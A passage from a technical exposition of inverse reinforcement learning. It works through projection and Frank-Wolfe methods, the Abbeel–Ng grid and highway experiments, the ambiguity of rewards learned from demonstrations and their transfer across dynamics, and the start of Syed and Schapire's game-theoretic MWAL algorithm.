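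This is the formula for an orthogonal projection, which gives the method its name. The next weights are μ_E − $\bar\mu_{\text{new}}$, and t is their length. The weights no longer have length 1, but multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best.

On the same example, the first two rounds go as before. The planner returns A, the average moves from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0), and the planner then returns B. The line from (0.6, 0) to B has direction (−0.6, 1), so α = 0.4/1.36 = 0.29 and the new average is (0.42, 0.29). The max-margin method had reached the expert by this stage, but the projection method is still 0.21 away. It continues as follows.

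| Round | Running average | Distance to the expert | Next weights | Planner's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0.72 | (0.60, 0.40) | A |
| 2 | (0.60, 0) | 0.40 | (0, 0.40) | B |
| 3 | (0.42, 0.29) | 0.21 | (0.18, 0.11) | A |
| 4 | (0.52, 0.24) | 0.17 | (0.08, 0.16) | B |
| 5 | (0.47, 0.31) | 0.15 | (0.13, 0.09) | A |
| 6 | (0.53, 0.28) | 0.14 | (0.07, 0.12) | B |

The average zigzags, first towards A, then towards B, and each step brings it closer to the expert by a smaller amount. It comes within 0.1 of the expert in the twelfth round but needs more than 1,100 rounds to come within 0.01. Progress is slow because of C, the arbitrary starting policy. C should have no share in the mixture, but each step removes only a fraction of its share, which is 40 percent after the first update and still 19 percent in the sixth round.

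Much of this slowness is avoidable. By the end of the second round, the list already contains A and B, and the closing quadratic program would mix them in the right proportions. The projection method continues anyway, because its stopping rule measures the distance from the running average and not from the best mixture. A designer could run the closing program every few rounds, but that would bring back the need for a solver.

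An estimate that no policy can match causes a different problem. On the two-lane road of the previous section, lucky recordings gave an estimate of 9 for a feature whose true maximum is 8.78. If the learner starts from a policy that accumulates 0, the formula gives α = 9/8.78, or 1.025. Since α is a policy's share of a mixture, the learner has to cap it at 1. The learner's distance from the estimate then never falls below 0.22, so if ε is smaller than that, the stopping rule never applies and the designer has to limit the number of rounds.

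### How many rounds the search can take

Abbeel and Ng prove in their first theorem that both versions stop after at most

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof follows one round and shows that the distance to the expert must shrink by a certain factor. Each of the k feature expectations lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two policies can be further apart than D = √k/(1 − γ). Let t be the present distance from the running average to the expert. The planner looks for the policy that lies furthest in the direction of w, which points from the average to the expert. The new policy therefore lies at least level with the expert in that direction, but it may be off to one side by up to D.

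In the worst case it is exactly level and off by the full D. The average, the expert and the new policy then form a right triangle, with the right angle at the expert and short sides t and D. The learner moves to the point on the long side that is nearest the expert, whose distance from the expert is the height of the triangle, tD/√(D² + t²). So

$$\frac{t_{\text{new}}}{t}\le\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+t^2}}=\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{k+(1-\gamma)^2t^2}}$$

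The max-margin method does at least as well in a round that starts from the same list, because it picks the nearest point among all mixtures, including those on this line. The published lemma has k where this formula has √k, because its proof bounds the length of the vectors by k/(1 − γ). That bound is valid but loose, and it would make the number of rounds grow with the square of k. The theorem's proof uses the correct length, which has √k.

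As long as t is above ε, each round multiplies the distance by at most √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). The distance starts at no more than D, so it falls to ε within roughly 2k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(√k/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds, which is the theorem's bound.

The logarithm appears only because this last step uses the slowest factor for every round, whereas the early rounds, when t is large, reduce the distance faster. Squaring the inequality and taking reciprocals gives 1/t²_new ≥ 1/t² + 1/D², so each round adds at least 1/D² to the inverse square of the distance. After n rounds the distance is at most D/√n, so k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds suffice.

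Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds in their driving experiments, which used 15 features. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible total, the theorem allows about 11,000 rounds, or 1,500 in the version without the logarithm. The bound is pessimistic partly because it allows for two policies that differ by the maximum in every feature at once. On their grid, each feature indicates whether the agent is in a particular region, and the agent can be in only one region at a time. Two policies can therefore be at most √2/(1 − γ) apart, compared with 8/(1 − γ) in the general formula for 64 regions. This reduces the bound from 6,400 rounds to 200. The theorem is still useful because it rules out a search that never ends or takes exponentially long, but it doesn't predict how long a designer will wait. That also depends on the planner, which has to solve a complete reinforcement-learning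 problem in every round.

### The Frank-Wolfe method

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. The Frank-Wolfe method minimises a smooth convex function (one shaped like a bowl) over a convex region. At each step, it computes the downhill direction at the current point, finds the point of the region furthest in that direction, and moves part of the way towards it. It suits problems where finding such an extreme point is easy but finding the nearest point of the region is hard.

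In apprenticeship learning, the function that Frank-Wolfe minimizes is half the squared distance to the expert, and the region consists of the feature expectations of all mixed policies. The downhill direction is μ_E − $\bar\mu$, which the projection method uses as its reward weights. The planner finds the furthest point in that direction by finding the policy with the highest reward under those weights. The best distance to move is the α in the update formula, capped at 1. Zahavy and colleagues note that the name "projection method" is ironic, because specialists value Frank-Wolfe for being "projection-free", meaning that it never has to project a point onto the whole region, which has an astronomical number of corners.

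With this identification, results about the Frank-Wolfe method also apply to apprenticeship learning. The standard analysis gives the bound on the number of rounds without the logarithm. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi (2015) explain the zigzag in *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants*. When the solution lies on the boundary of the region, the method slows down because its steps alternate between the corners of the face that contains the solution. The error, here the squared distance, then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, and older results they cite show that it cannot fall much faster for a large class of problems. Reducing the distance tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many rounds, which fits the increase from twelve rounds to more than 1,100 in the example.

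The unfavourable case is the usual one in apprenticeship learning. If the expert is optimal for some weighted sum of the features, and that sum is not the same for every policy, the expert's feature expectations lie on the boundary of the achievable region, because no policy gets further in the direction of those weights. An estimate from a few recordings may fall outside the region, and then the nearest achievable point is also on the boundary.

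In 1970, Wolfe proposed a remedy called "away steps". Before each move, the learner compares the usual step towards the best new policy with a step away from the worst policy in the current mixture, and takes the one that reduces the distance to the expert more steeply. In the example, the first two steps are the same as before and bring the average to (0.42, 0.29). C then has a 28 percent share and is the worst policy in the mixture under the current weights, so the learner steps away from it until its share is zero. This moves the average to (0.59, 0.41). Another away step, from B, moves it exactly to the expert's (0.6, 0.4). The successive distances from the expert are 0.72, 0.40, 0.21, 0.014 and 0.

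Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi proved that with away steps the error shrinks geometrically, which optimisation theorists call linear convergence. Their proof covers any region with finitely many corners and any strongly convex function, such as the squared distance. Earlier proofs had depended on how far the solution was from the boundary, which can be arbitrarily little. Zahavy and colleagues applied the result to apprenticeship learning. The squared distance after n rounds is at most its starting value times exp(−ρn), with

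$$\rho=\frac{(1-\gamma)^2\,\Delta^2}{8k}$$

where Δ is the facial distance of the region, the smallest gap between one of its faces and the corners that are not on that face, mixtures of those corners included. The triangle of A, B and C has Δ = 0.71 and so ρ = 1/32. That guarantees a distance of 0.01 within about 274 rounds, against 20,000 from the bound for the projection method.

How much this helps in a large task is unclear, because ρ depends on Δ. A region with very many corners can have faces that nearly touch the corners beside them, which would make Δ tiny and the guaranteed rate very slow. Zahavy and colleagues leave bounding Δ from the properties of the task as an open problem.

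In their experiments, the away-step version had a clear advantage over the plain method, both on a 5 × 5 grid over 100 rounds and in a small driving simulator over 50, with ten runs of each. The researchers planned with ordinary Q-learning, which finds only approximately optimal policies, and estimated feature expectations from simulated runs. The gap between the methods widened when they used more computation for planning and estimation. The comparison supports the theory, but both tasks are too small to settle whether the advantage carries over to larger problems.

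Zahavy and colleagues also analysed a version in which the learner can only estimate its own feature expectations from simulated runs. This version keeps the 1/n rate, but the number of runs per round has to grow with the square of the round number.

The max-margin method is also a form of Frank-Wolfe. After each call to the planner, the fully corrective variant of Frank-Wolfe recomputes the best mixture of all the policies found so far, which is what step 2 of the max-margin method does. Zahavy and colleagues call the two "exactly equivalent" in their 2021 paper. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi also proved linear convergence for the fully corrective variant, so one of the two algorithms from 2004 already had the faster guarantee, although nobody had shown it at the time.

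The 2021 paper mistakenly adds that the 2004 experiments had already shown this faster convergence of max-margin. Abbeel and Ng compared the two versions on their grid, averaging over 40 runs of up to 30 rounds, and found similar rates, "with the projection version doing slightly better". This result is consistent with the theory. Full correction is at least as good as a projection step when both start from the same point with the same list, but the two versions then pass different weights to the planner and collect different policies, so max-margin isn't guaranteed to be ahead ten rounds later. A better rate in the long run is also weak evidence of faster convergence in the first 30 rounds.

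*Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* keeps a similar bound on the number of rounds and makes each round quadratically faster in the number of features and actions. However, the algorithm's running time grows far more steeply as the permitted error shrinks or the horizon lengthens.

### The grid experiments

Abbeel and Ng compared the two versions on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16 × 16 cells. Each region had one feature, equal to 1 when the agent was inside it. The agent could try to move in four directions, but each action had a 30 percent chance of failing and producing a random move instead. Each region had a 10 percent chance of carrying a positive reward, so a typical grid had around six rewarding regions. The expert was the optimal policy for that reward, the discount factor was 0.99, and runs began in random cells.

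A further experiment on these grids asked how many demonstrations the learner needs. The number of recorded runs went from one to 100,000, and three simple imitators served as a comparison:

- One was the cloning baseline from the first section, which copies the expert cell by cell and moves at random in cells the expert never visited.
- Another treated all cells of a region alike and chose each action as often as the expert had chosen it in that region.
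- The last one always took the expert's most frequent action in the region.

Averaged over 20 grids, the IRL learner approached the expert's performance after a few recorded runs, far fewer than any imitator needed. The imitators that treated a region as a unit did better than the cell-by-cell copier when data were scarce, but they never reached the expert's level, because a good route can require different moves in different parts of a region. The cell-by-cell copier could in principle reproduce the expert, but it had to learn what to do in 16,384 cells. With a discount factor of 0.99, only the first few hundred steps of a run matter much, and they cover a small part of the grid. The IRL learner had to estimate only 64 numbers. It needed even fewer runs when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried a reward, but not how much.

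The experiment supports the argument that a reward can describe a task more compactly than a policy can, but its design favours IRL. The true reward was an exact weighted sum of the features the learner had. The learner also had a perfect model of the grid and an exact planner, neither of which the imitators could use. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge this and say they were mainly interested in how often an expert must demonstrate a task, not in how a learner learns the dynamics.

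The third advantage is that IRL was scored by the value of the best policy on its list, which can be identified only by someone who knows the true reward. In practice, a learner would have to use the mixture or rely on a person's judgement. The mixture is guaranteed to come close to the expert if the estimate is good, so the ranking would probably stay the same, but with only a handful of recorded runs the published curve may overstate how well the method performs.

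### Five ways of driving

The driving experiments use a simulated three-lane highway. The learner's car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour), faster than all the other traffic, so it can avoid some collisions only by leaving the road. Its five actions are steering to one of the three lanes and driving on the verge to the left or right. Five features record which of these positions the car is in, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero means a collision.

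One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, giving 1,200 samples per style at ten samples a second. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and otherwise prefers lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" keeps to the right lane but swerves onto the verge to avoid cars, while "right lane nasty" drives on the right verge and comes back onto the road to hit them. The last style stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars. Several of these styles are deliberately terrible driving, which an algorithm with a built-in definition of good driving could not have imitated.

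For each driving style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, planning on a simplified, discrete version of the simulator, and a person then picked one policy by inspection. The table compares that policy with the expert's demonstration, giving the expert's figure first in each cell. Abbeel and Ng report the figures as fractions of 1, but they can be read as percentages of driving time because the expert's all correspond to whole numbers of samples out of 1,200.

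| Style | In collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 9.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 10.5 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
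| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Four of the five learned drivers spend their time as their teacher did, to within about four percentage points in every column. The paper doesn't explain why the teacher's lane figures for the two right-lane styles mirror each other to the last printed digit, which is a surprising coincidence for two separate drives.

The nasty driver is the exception. It spends 32 percent of its time in the middle lane, compared with the teacher's 47 percent, and is in collision slightly more often than the teacher. If the teacher wanted only to hit cars, as the description of the style suggests, then lanes don't matter and the learned policy outdoes the demonstration, but it falls short if the teacher also cared about lanes.

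The experiment does not show which of these readings is right, because the researcher demonstrated each style by driving and nobody wrote down a reward for it. On the grid, Abbeel and Ng could compare the learner's total under the true reward with the expert's. In the simulator they had no true reward to use, and they say they cannot report performance in that sense. They claim that in every case the algorithm was "qualitatively able to mimic the demonstrated driving style", and they offer the table and videos as evidence.

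The table is weaker evidence than a measured reward would be. The learner was trained to match these features, so agreement on them shows that the search worked, but not that the features capture what matters about a driving style. For example, the features leave out cars in neighbouring lanes, so a teacher who avoided driving alongside other cars could produce the same figures as one who didn't care. A person also chose the policy by eye, so the result depends partly on that person's judgement, and there is no record of how many of the other policies on the list looked wrong. The driving experiments also didn't test a learner that simply copied the teacher, which might have done as well.

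Small differences in the table can matter too. The learned nice driver's collision figure, which rounds to zero above, is 0.0001 in the original. At ten samples a second, that is a tenth of a second in collision for every 17 minutes of driving. This adds a negligible amount to the distance between feature expectations and barely lowers a reward whose weights add up to 1, but a driver who put avoiding collisions first would hardly consider the learned policy a match for the expert's.

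## What the learned reward does and does not reveal

Abbeel and Ng guarantee how well the learner performs, but not that its weights match the expert's. In the example with actions A, B and C, the last weights the learner tried rewarded only B, although the expert chose A more often. The weights from the driving experiment likewise may not show what each driver wanted.

### The weights behind the five driving styles

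The table gives the weights behind the policy that Abbeel and Ng picked for each style, rounded to three decimals. They print six of the 15 weights.

| Style | Collision | Left verge | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
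| Right lane nasty | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Many of the learned reward weights have the expected sign. The nice driver's reward penalises collisions and driving on either verge, and it favours the right lane. The rewards of both nasty drivers give collisions a positive weight. Abbeel and Ng remark that the values "generally make intuitive sense", but add that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

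The last row shows that this addition was justified. The middle-lane driver never used either side lane, yet the penalty on the right lane is nearly twice that on the left. The driver also ignored other cars, but the weight on collisions is slightly positive rather than zero.

Both oddities come from the way the search works. The learner computes its weights by taking the teacher's feature expectations and subtracting those of its current mixture of policies, so a negative weight only means that the mixture had more of that feature than the teacher. In every row the five position weights add up to zero, apart from rounding, as they must if each is the difference between two shares of the same driving time. The middle-lane teacher spent no time in the side lanes, so the weights for those lanes are the negative of the mixture's time in them, up to a scale factor. The earlier policies had used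 the right lane almost twice as much as the left. A search that began with a different random policy might have put the larger penalty on the left lane.

The collision weight is positive because the teacher, who drove straight through other cars, spent slightly more time in collision than the mixture did. The positive weight does no harm on the simulated highway, where the middle-lane weight is about 86 times as large and the car's speed is fixed. But if the car could brake, a learner that planned with the printed weights would have a slight incentive to hit the car ahead rather than slow down.

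However, the planner found each policy by maximising the reward in that row, and the policy drives much as the teacher did. The weights therefore describe one of many goals that lead to similar behaviour on this highway.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The two-lane road from the first section, where the reward is 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left, shows which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged.

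Multiplying all the reward weights by the same positive number, for example changing (1, 0) to (3, 0), doesn't change which actions are best. Watching a driver who always takes the best action therefore doesn't show whether the driver cares about lanes a lot or a little.

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference either. Changing the rewards from (1, 0) to (6, 5) raises the value of every policy by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so their ranking stays the same. This holds only if the road never ends. If drivers could stop at any time and collect nothing from then on, one with rewards of (1, 0) would carry on, but one with rewards of (−4, −5) would stop at once.

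Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. It assigns an arbitrary number Ψ(s), called a potential, to each state, and adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every MDP, as Cao and colleagues recount. The reason is that the added terms cancel along any run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Psi(s_{t+1})-\Psi(s_t)\big)=-\Psi(s_0)$$

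The total changes by an amount that depends only on where the run starts, and the driver cannot influence that.

If the left lane has a potential of 10 and the right lane a potential of 0, moving from right to left earns 1 + 9 = 10, moving back earns −10, staying left earns −1, and staying right still earns 1. Staying right remains better than going left and coming straight back. It earns a discounted total of 10, while the detour earns 10 − 9 + 8.1 = 9.1, the same as under the original reward. The large reward for moving left could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the driver likes that move. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which all potentials are equal.

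If the expert never randomises, even more rewards fit the demonstrations. Cao and colleagues mention one that is positive for whatever the expert does and zero for everything else. It fits perfectly but only encodes the expert's policy, so a learner that plans with it under new conditions will repeat the old actions.

### What one environment leaves open

An expert who sometimes takes the second-best action provides more information, because the odds between two actions show how much better one is than the other. The standard model assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with a weight λ on the bonus. The expert then takes action a in state s with probability

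$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big),$$

where V(s) is the value of the state, bonus included, and Q(s,a) is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

If λ is known, the scale of the reward is fixed, but the demonstrations show the policy π and not the value function V. Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any set of numbers, and that each choice gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is optimal. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so n numbers remain undetermined, one for each state. On the two-lane road, the reward has four numbers, and the driver's behaviour gives two constraints on them.

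A learned reward is risky in a new environment because the formula includes the transition probabilities P. The shaped reward above gives the same policy in every environment if the learner receives it for the moves the car actually makes. But an IRL program that learns a reward for each lane and action stores only the average over each action's possible outcomes. When lane changes succeed four times in five, these averages are 1 for keeping right, 8.2 for trying to leave the right lane, −1 for keeping left and −8.2 for trying to leave the left lane.

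Suppose the learner uses this table in heavy traffic, where only one attempt in ten to change lanes succeeds. It can now collect 8.2 repeatedly for trying to move left, because the car usually stays where it is. Its best policy is to keep trying until it succeeds and then stay in the left lane, which is the opposite of what the expert does. Starting from the right lane, it earns 5.26 under the true reward, compared with 10 for a driver who stays there. More generally, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, a reward learned under one set of dynamics may have the wrong optimal policies under any other set. A similar result holds for a change of discount factor.

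A designer can remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose λ = 1 and a driver in the right lane stays there three times out of four, while in the left lane the driver tries to switch three times out of four. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, so the 3 to 1 odds depend only on where the actions lead. This gives log 3 = 0.9 × 0.8 × (V(right) − V(left)), so V(right) is 1.53 higher than V(left). Substituting this difference into the formula makes the right lane's reward 1.25 higher than the left lane's. If the driver never randomised, we could infer only that the right lane's reward was at least as high as the left lane's.

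The assumption that the reward depends only on the state may be false, and the data can sometimes show this. If the odds were 3 to 1 in the right lane but 2 to 1 in the left, no reward that depends only on the lane would fit. Even if the assumption is true, it may not be enough to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues show that the reward stays ambiguous if, for example, the states form two groups and every action leads from one group to the other. This would apply to someone who spends every night at home and every day at work. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every home state and subtracting 1.11 from the reward of every work state changes none of their choices.

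### Demonstrations under different conditions

Another solution is to watch the same expert in two environments. Each set of demonstrations gives a formula for the reward with its own unknown V, and the two formulas must agree for every state and action. Cao and colleagues proved that this determines the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors. On the two-lane road, it is enough to watch the driver both when lane changes succeed four times in five and when they succeed half the time.

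Demonstrations under different conditions do not always reduce the ambiguity. Suppose a driver with γ = 0.9 succeeds in 40 percent of lane changes, and a driver with the same reward but γ = 0.8 succeeds in 90 percent. Each driver's behaviour then leaves open exactly the same shaping terms, so the second set of demonstrations removes none of the ambiguity. In general, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the reward remains ambiguous if a non-trivial shaping in one environment changes the reward in the same way as a shaping in the other. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement that no such shaping exists into a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check.

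These results assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the learner can fail when it doesn't. In its example, there are two states, and the expert earns a reward of 1 in one of them. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment, and a single action has a very small effect in the second. This pair of environments passes the rank test. But a reward of −1 in place of 1 explains the first expert's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. A learner that recovers this reversed reward does poorly in a third environment, where actions largely determine the next state.

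They therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with an angle that measures how much the remaining ambiguity about the reward differs between the two environments. Their bound on the loss in a new environment is inversely proportional to the square of the sine of half that angle, so halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. In a simulated grid with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward worked better in a south wind and in still air with the actions relabelled. The bound is of limited practical use because its multiplier can grow exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). With only one expert, they could still guarantee a limited loss in environments close to the expert's own.

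More recent statistical work studies how quickly an estimate improves with data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards linear in known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. Their error measure ignores differences in the weights that the demonstrations cannot reveal, so the reward can remain ambiguous however many demonstrations there are. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards compatible with the expert's behavior, and prove how fast their estimate approaches it. They acknowledge that the rule does not remove the ambiguity. Like Ng and Russell's preference for a large margin, it is a convention, and the expert's own reward may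 be a different one of the compatible rewards.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates. After an initial round through every available set of dynamics, the learner selects the set with the highest expected information gain about the reward. They tested this on random tasks with 20 states, five actions and ten sets of training dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The table gives these losses multiplied by 100. The active learner shown skips the initial round and did slightly better than the version that includes it.

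| Learner | Training dynamics evenly different | Training dynamics unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, dynamics chosen by the learner | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one dynamics only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one dynamics only | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation designed to be robust, several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

The comparison between the third and fourth rows is the most important test of the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. When the expert demonstrated under only one set of dynamics, the cloned policy lost less under new dynamics than a policy planned for the inferred reward. IRL did much better with demonstrations from several sets of dynamics, but when these were evenly different, robust imitation gained most of the same benefit without inferring a reward. So the rewards transferred mainly because the demonstrations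 were varied. The tests also favoured IRL, because the expert was a program that followed the assumed model exactly and the tasks were small enough for exact planning.

In a second experiment, on 100 random mazes, the learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Such mazes can still be informative, because if a randomising expert wanders aimlessly through an open maze, all the places it can reach must be equally good. The active learner without the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to reach the level that took 100 when the learner went through the mazes in turn. Villin and colleagues also prove that one source of error remains however many demonstrations the learner requests. If a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments exposes, the learner has to guess that part.

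### Parking, walking and aerobatics

Abbeel, Ng and their colleagues at Stanford applied IRL to harder control problems after 2004. Kathy Ge's slides on Abbeel and Ng's method, from a University of Toronto course, describe three of these projects.

In the parking-lot project, a teacher drove through one lot, and the learner then had to navigate another, given a map, a starting point and a destination. The reward traded off the curvature and smoothness of the path, its distance from obstacles, and its alignment with the main directions of the lot. The designers chose these terms, and IRL supplied their weights. The teacher demonstrated a "nice" style, a "sloppy" one and one that allowed driving in reverse, and the slides show a path for each.

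This is a real change of setting, but a mild one in light of the theory. A reward with a separate number for every state and action can include any shaping term, but a reward built from a few features, such as curvature and obstacle distance, usually can't, because few potentials produce a shaping term that is a weighted sum of those features. The designers had therefore probably removed most of the ambiguity before the teacher started driving. The reward could transfer largely because they had already worked out what matters when parking and chosen features that mean the same thing in every parking lot.

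The quadruped project, by Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2008), used 25 features and relied less on watching an expert perform. The robot walked straight across a fairly simple board, and the teacher marked the best foothold in a small area around each of its steps, about 20 in all, along with the best path for the body. The teacher did not have to demonstrate a full sequence of footsteps across the terrain. Each label implies that the chosen foothold is better than every other one nearby, so even 20 or so labels provide many comparisons for setting the 25 weights. Given a height map, the learner then planned paths over unseen terrain. The examples in the slides include difficult ground and stairs. IRL again supplied the weights, while people designed the features and split the task into choosing a body path and choosing footholds.

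The slides name the helicopter's manoeuvres, which include flips, funnels and one called "chaos". A diagram shows the teacher's flight going into a program that learns the reward. A model of the helicopter's dynamics and a control algorithm then turn that reward into a controller. A successful flip depends on the reward, the model and the algorithm together, so it is weak evidence about the reward itself. The slides also don't describe a test in which the dynamics or the manoeuvre changed after the demonstration.

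The slides credit apprenticeship learning with solving "highly challenging, previously unsolved" control problems in walking and flight. This may be true, but they give no success rates for any of the three projects and no comparison with hand-tuned weights, which would be needed to separate the contribution of IRL from that of the features and planners. The parking and walking projects illustrate that a few learned weights can be useful in a new place. They don't show that the teacher used the same weights, though a robot can park well even if the teacher didn't.

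### When matching the behaviour is enough

A company can make a car drive as its teacher did on the same kind of road by matching the teacher's feature expectations, even if the learned reward weights are wrong.

If the company wants to change the task but not the dynamics, it needs to know more. Suppose it adds the right-lane toll from the first section. An unknown shaping term is harmless because it still adds the same amount to every policy. But the company needs to know the reward's scale, because drivers with rewards of (1, 0.99) and (1, 0) should respond differently to the toll. Demonstrations by a driver who always takes the best action don't show which rewards the driver has.

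The learner must know the reward even more precisely if the vehicle or traffic changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note, citing their earlier work, that guaranteeing the right policy under any new dynamics requires knowing the reward up to a constant. Less precise knowledge is enough if conditions change only slightly, or if the designer has good reason to believe that the reward depends on only a few known features.

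A biologist can predict a bee's flights over a familiar meadow with any reward that fits its observed behavior. To learn how the bee weighs nectar against the effort of flying, the biologist would have to observe it under several conditions, such as different winds, and would still have to make an assumption about how randomly it chooses.

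## Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations gets about the same reward as the expert, so it can't do much better. Suppose we add a fourth action, D, with features (0.7, 0.6), to the task with actions A (1, 0), B (0, 1) and C (0, 0). The expert's feature expectations are still (0.6, 0.4), so D exceeds them on both features. If both features are desirable, a learner could beat the expert by taking D.

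The max-margin method finds D but ends up mixing it with A and C. Starting from C, the planner returns D in the first round and A in the second. The search then ends because a mixture of 13 percent A, 67 percent D and 20 percent C has feature expectations of exactly (0.6, 0.4). The learner takes the worthless action C a fifth of the time only to lower its totals to the expert's.

In 2007, Syed and Schapire proposed that the learner instead try to beat the expert by the largest margin it can guarantee. This requires the designer to know whether more of each feature is good or bad.

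### A game between the apprentice and an adversary

Syed and Schapire require the reward weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. They allow features between −1 and 1, so the designer can enter a harmful feature, such as collisions, with its sign reversed. The apprentice picks a mixed policy ψ, and an imaginary adversary then picks the weights under which that policy compares worst with the expert. The apprentice wants the policy that does best against this adversary:

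$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big)$$

This is a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, with value v\*. The adversary is a way to cover every reward the designer considers possible. Its best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice's lead over the expert is smallest, so the apprentice should make its smallest lead as large as possible. The table shows each action's lead over the expert in the example.

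| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Second feature | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Always taking D guarantees the apprentice a gain of 0.1 over the expert. It can do slightly better by taking D with probability 8/9 and A with probability 1/9, which gives feature expectations of (0.733, 0.533). Both are 0.133 higher than the expert's, so the apprentice earns 0.133 more than the expert under every reward the adversary may choose. No policy can guarantee more, because under weights of 2/3 and 1/3 the best actions, A and D, earn 0.667, which is 0.133 more than the expert's 0.533.

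The value of the game is never negative. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the value is the same if the adversary moves first. In that case, the apprentice knows the reward and can choose the best policy for it, which is at least as good as the expert's. The value is zero if the expert is optimal for some allowed set of weights, because the adversary can choose those weights.

### Playing the game with multiplicative weights

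Written out in full, the game has one column for every deterministic policy, which is far too many for a standard solver. Syed and Schapire therefore adapted an algorithm by Freund and Schapire that solves a game without listing all its columns. Their version, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), works as follows:

1. Give each of the k features a weight of 1, and choose a number of rounds T.
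2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one.
3. Run the planner with these weights as the reward.
4. Compute the new policy's feature expectations μ.
5. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β raised to the power gᵢ, where

$$g_i=\frac{(1-\gamma)(\mu_i-\mu_{E,i})+2}{4},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}}$$

6. Return to step 2 until T rounds are over, then output the mixture that picks each of the T policies with equal probability.

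The score gᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and increases as the policy does better relative to the expert on that feature. Since β is below 1, a higher score shrinks the feature's weight more, so the reward shifts towards the features on which the last policy did relatively badly.

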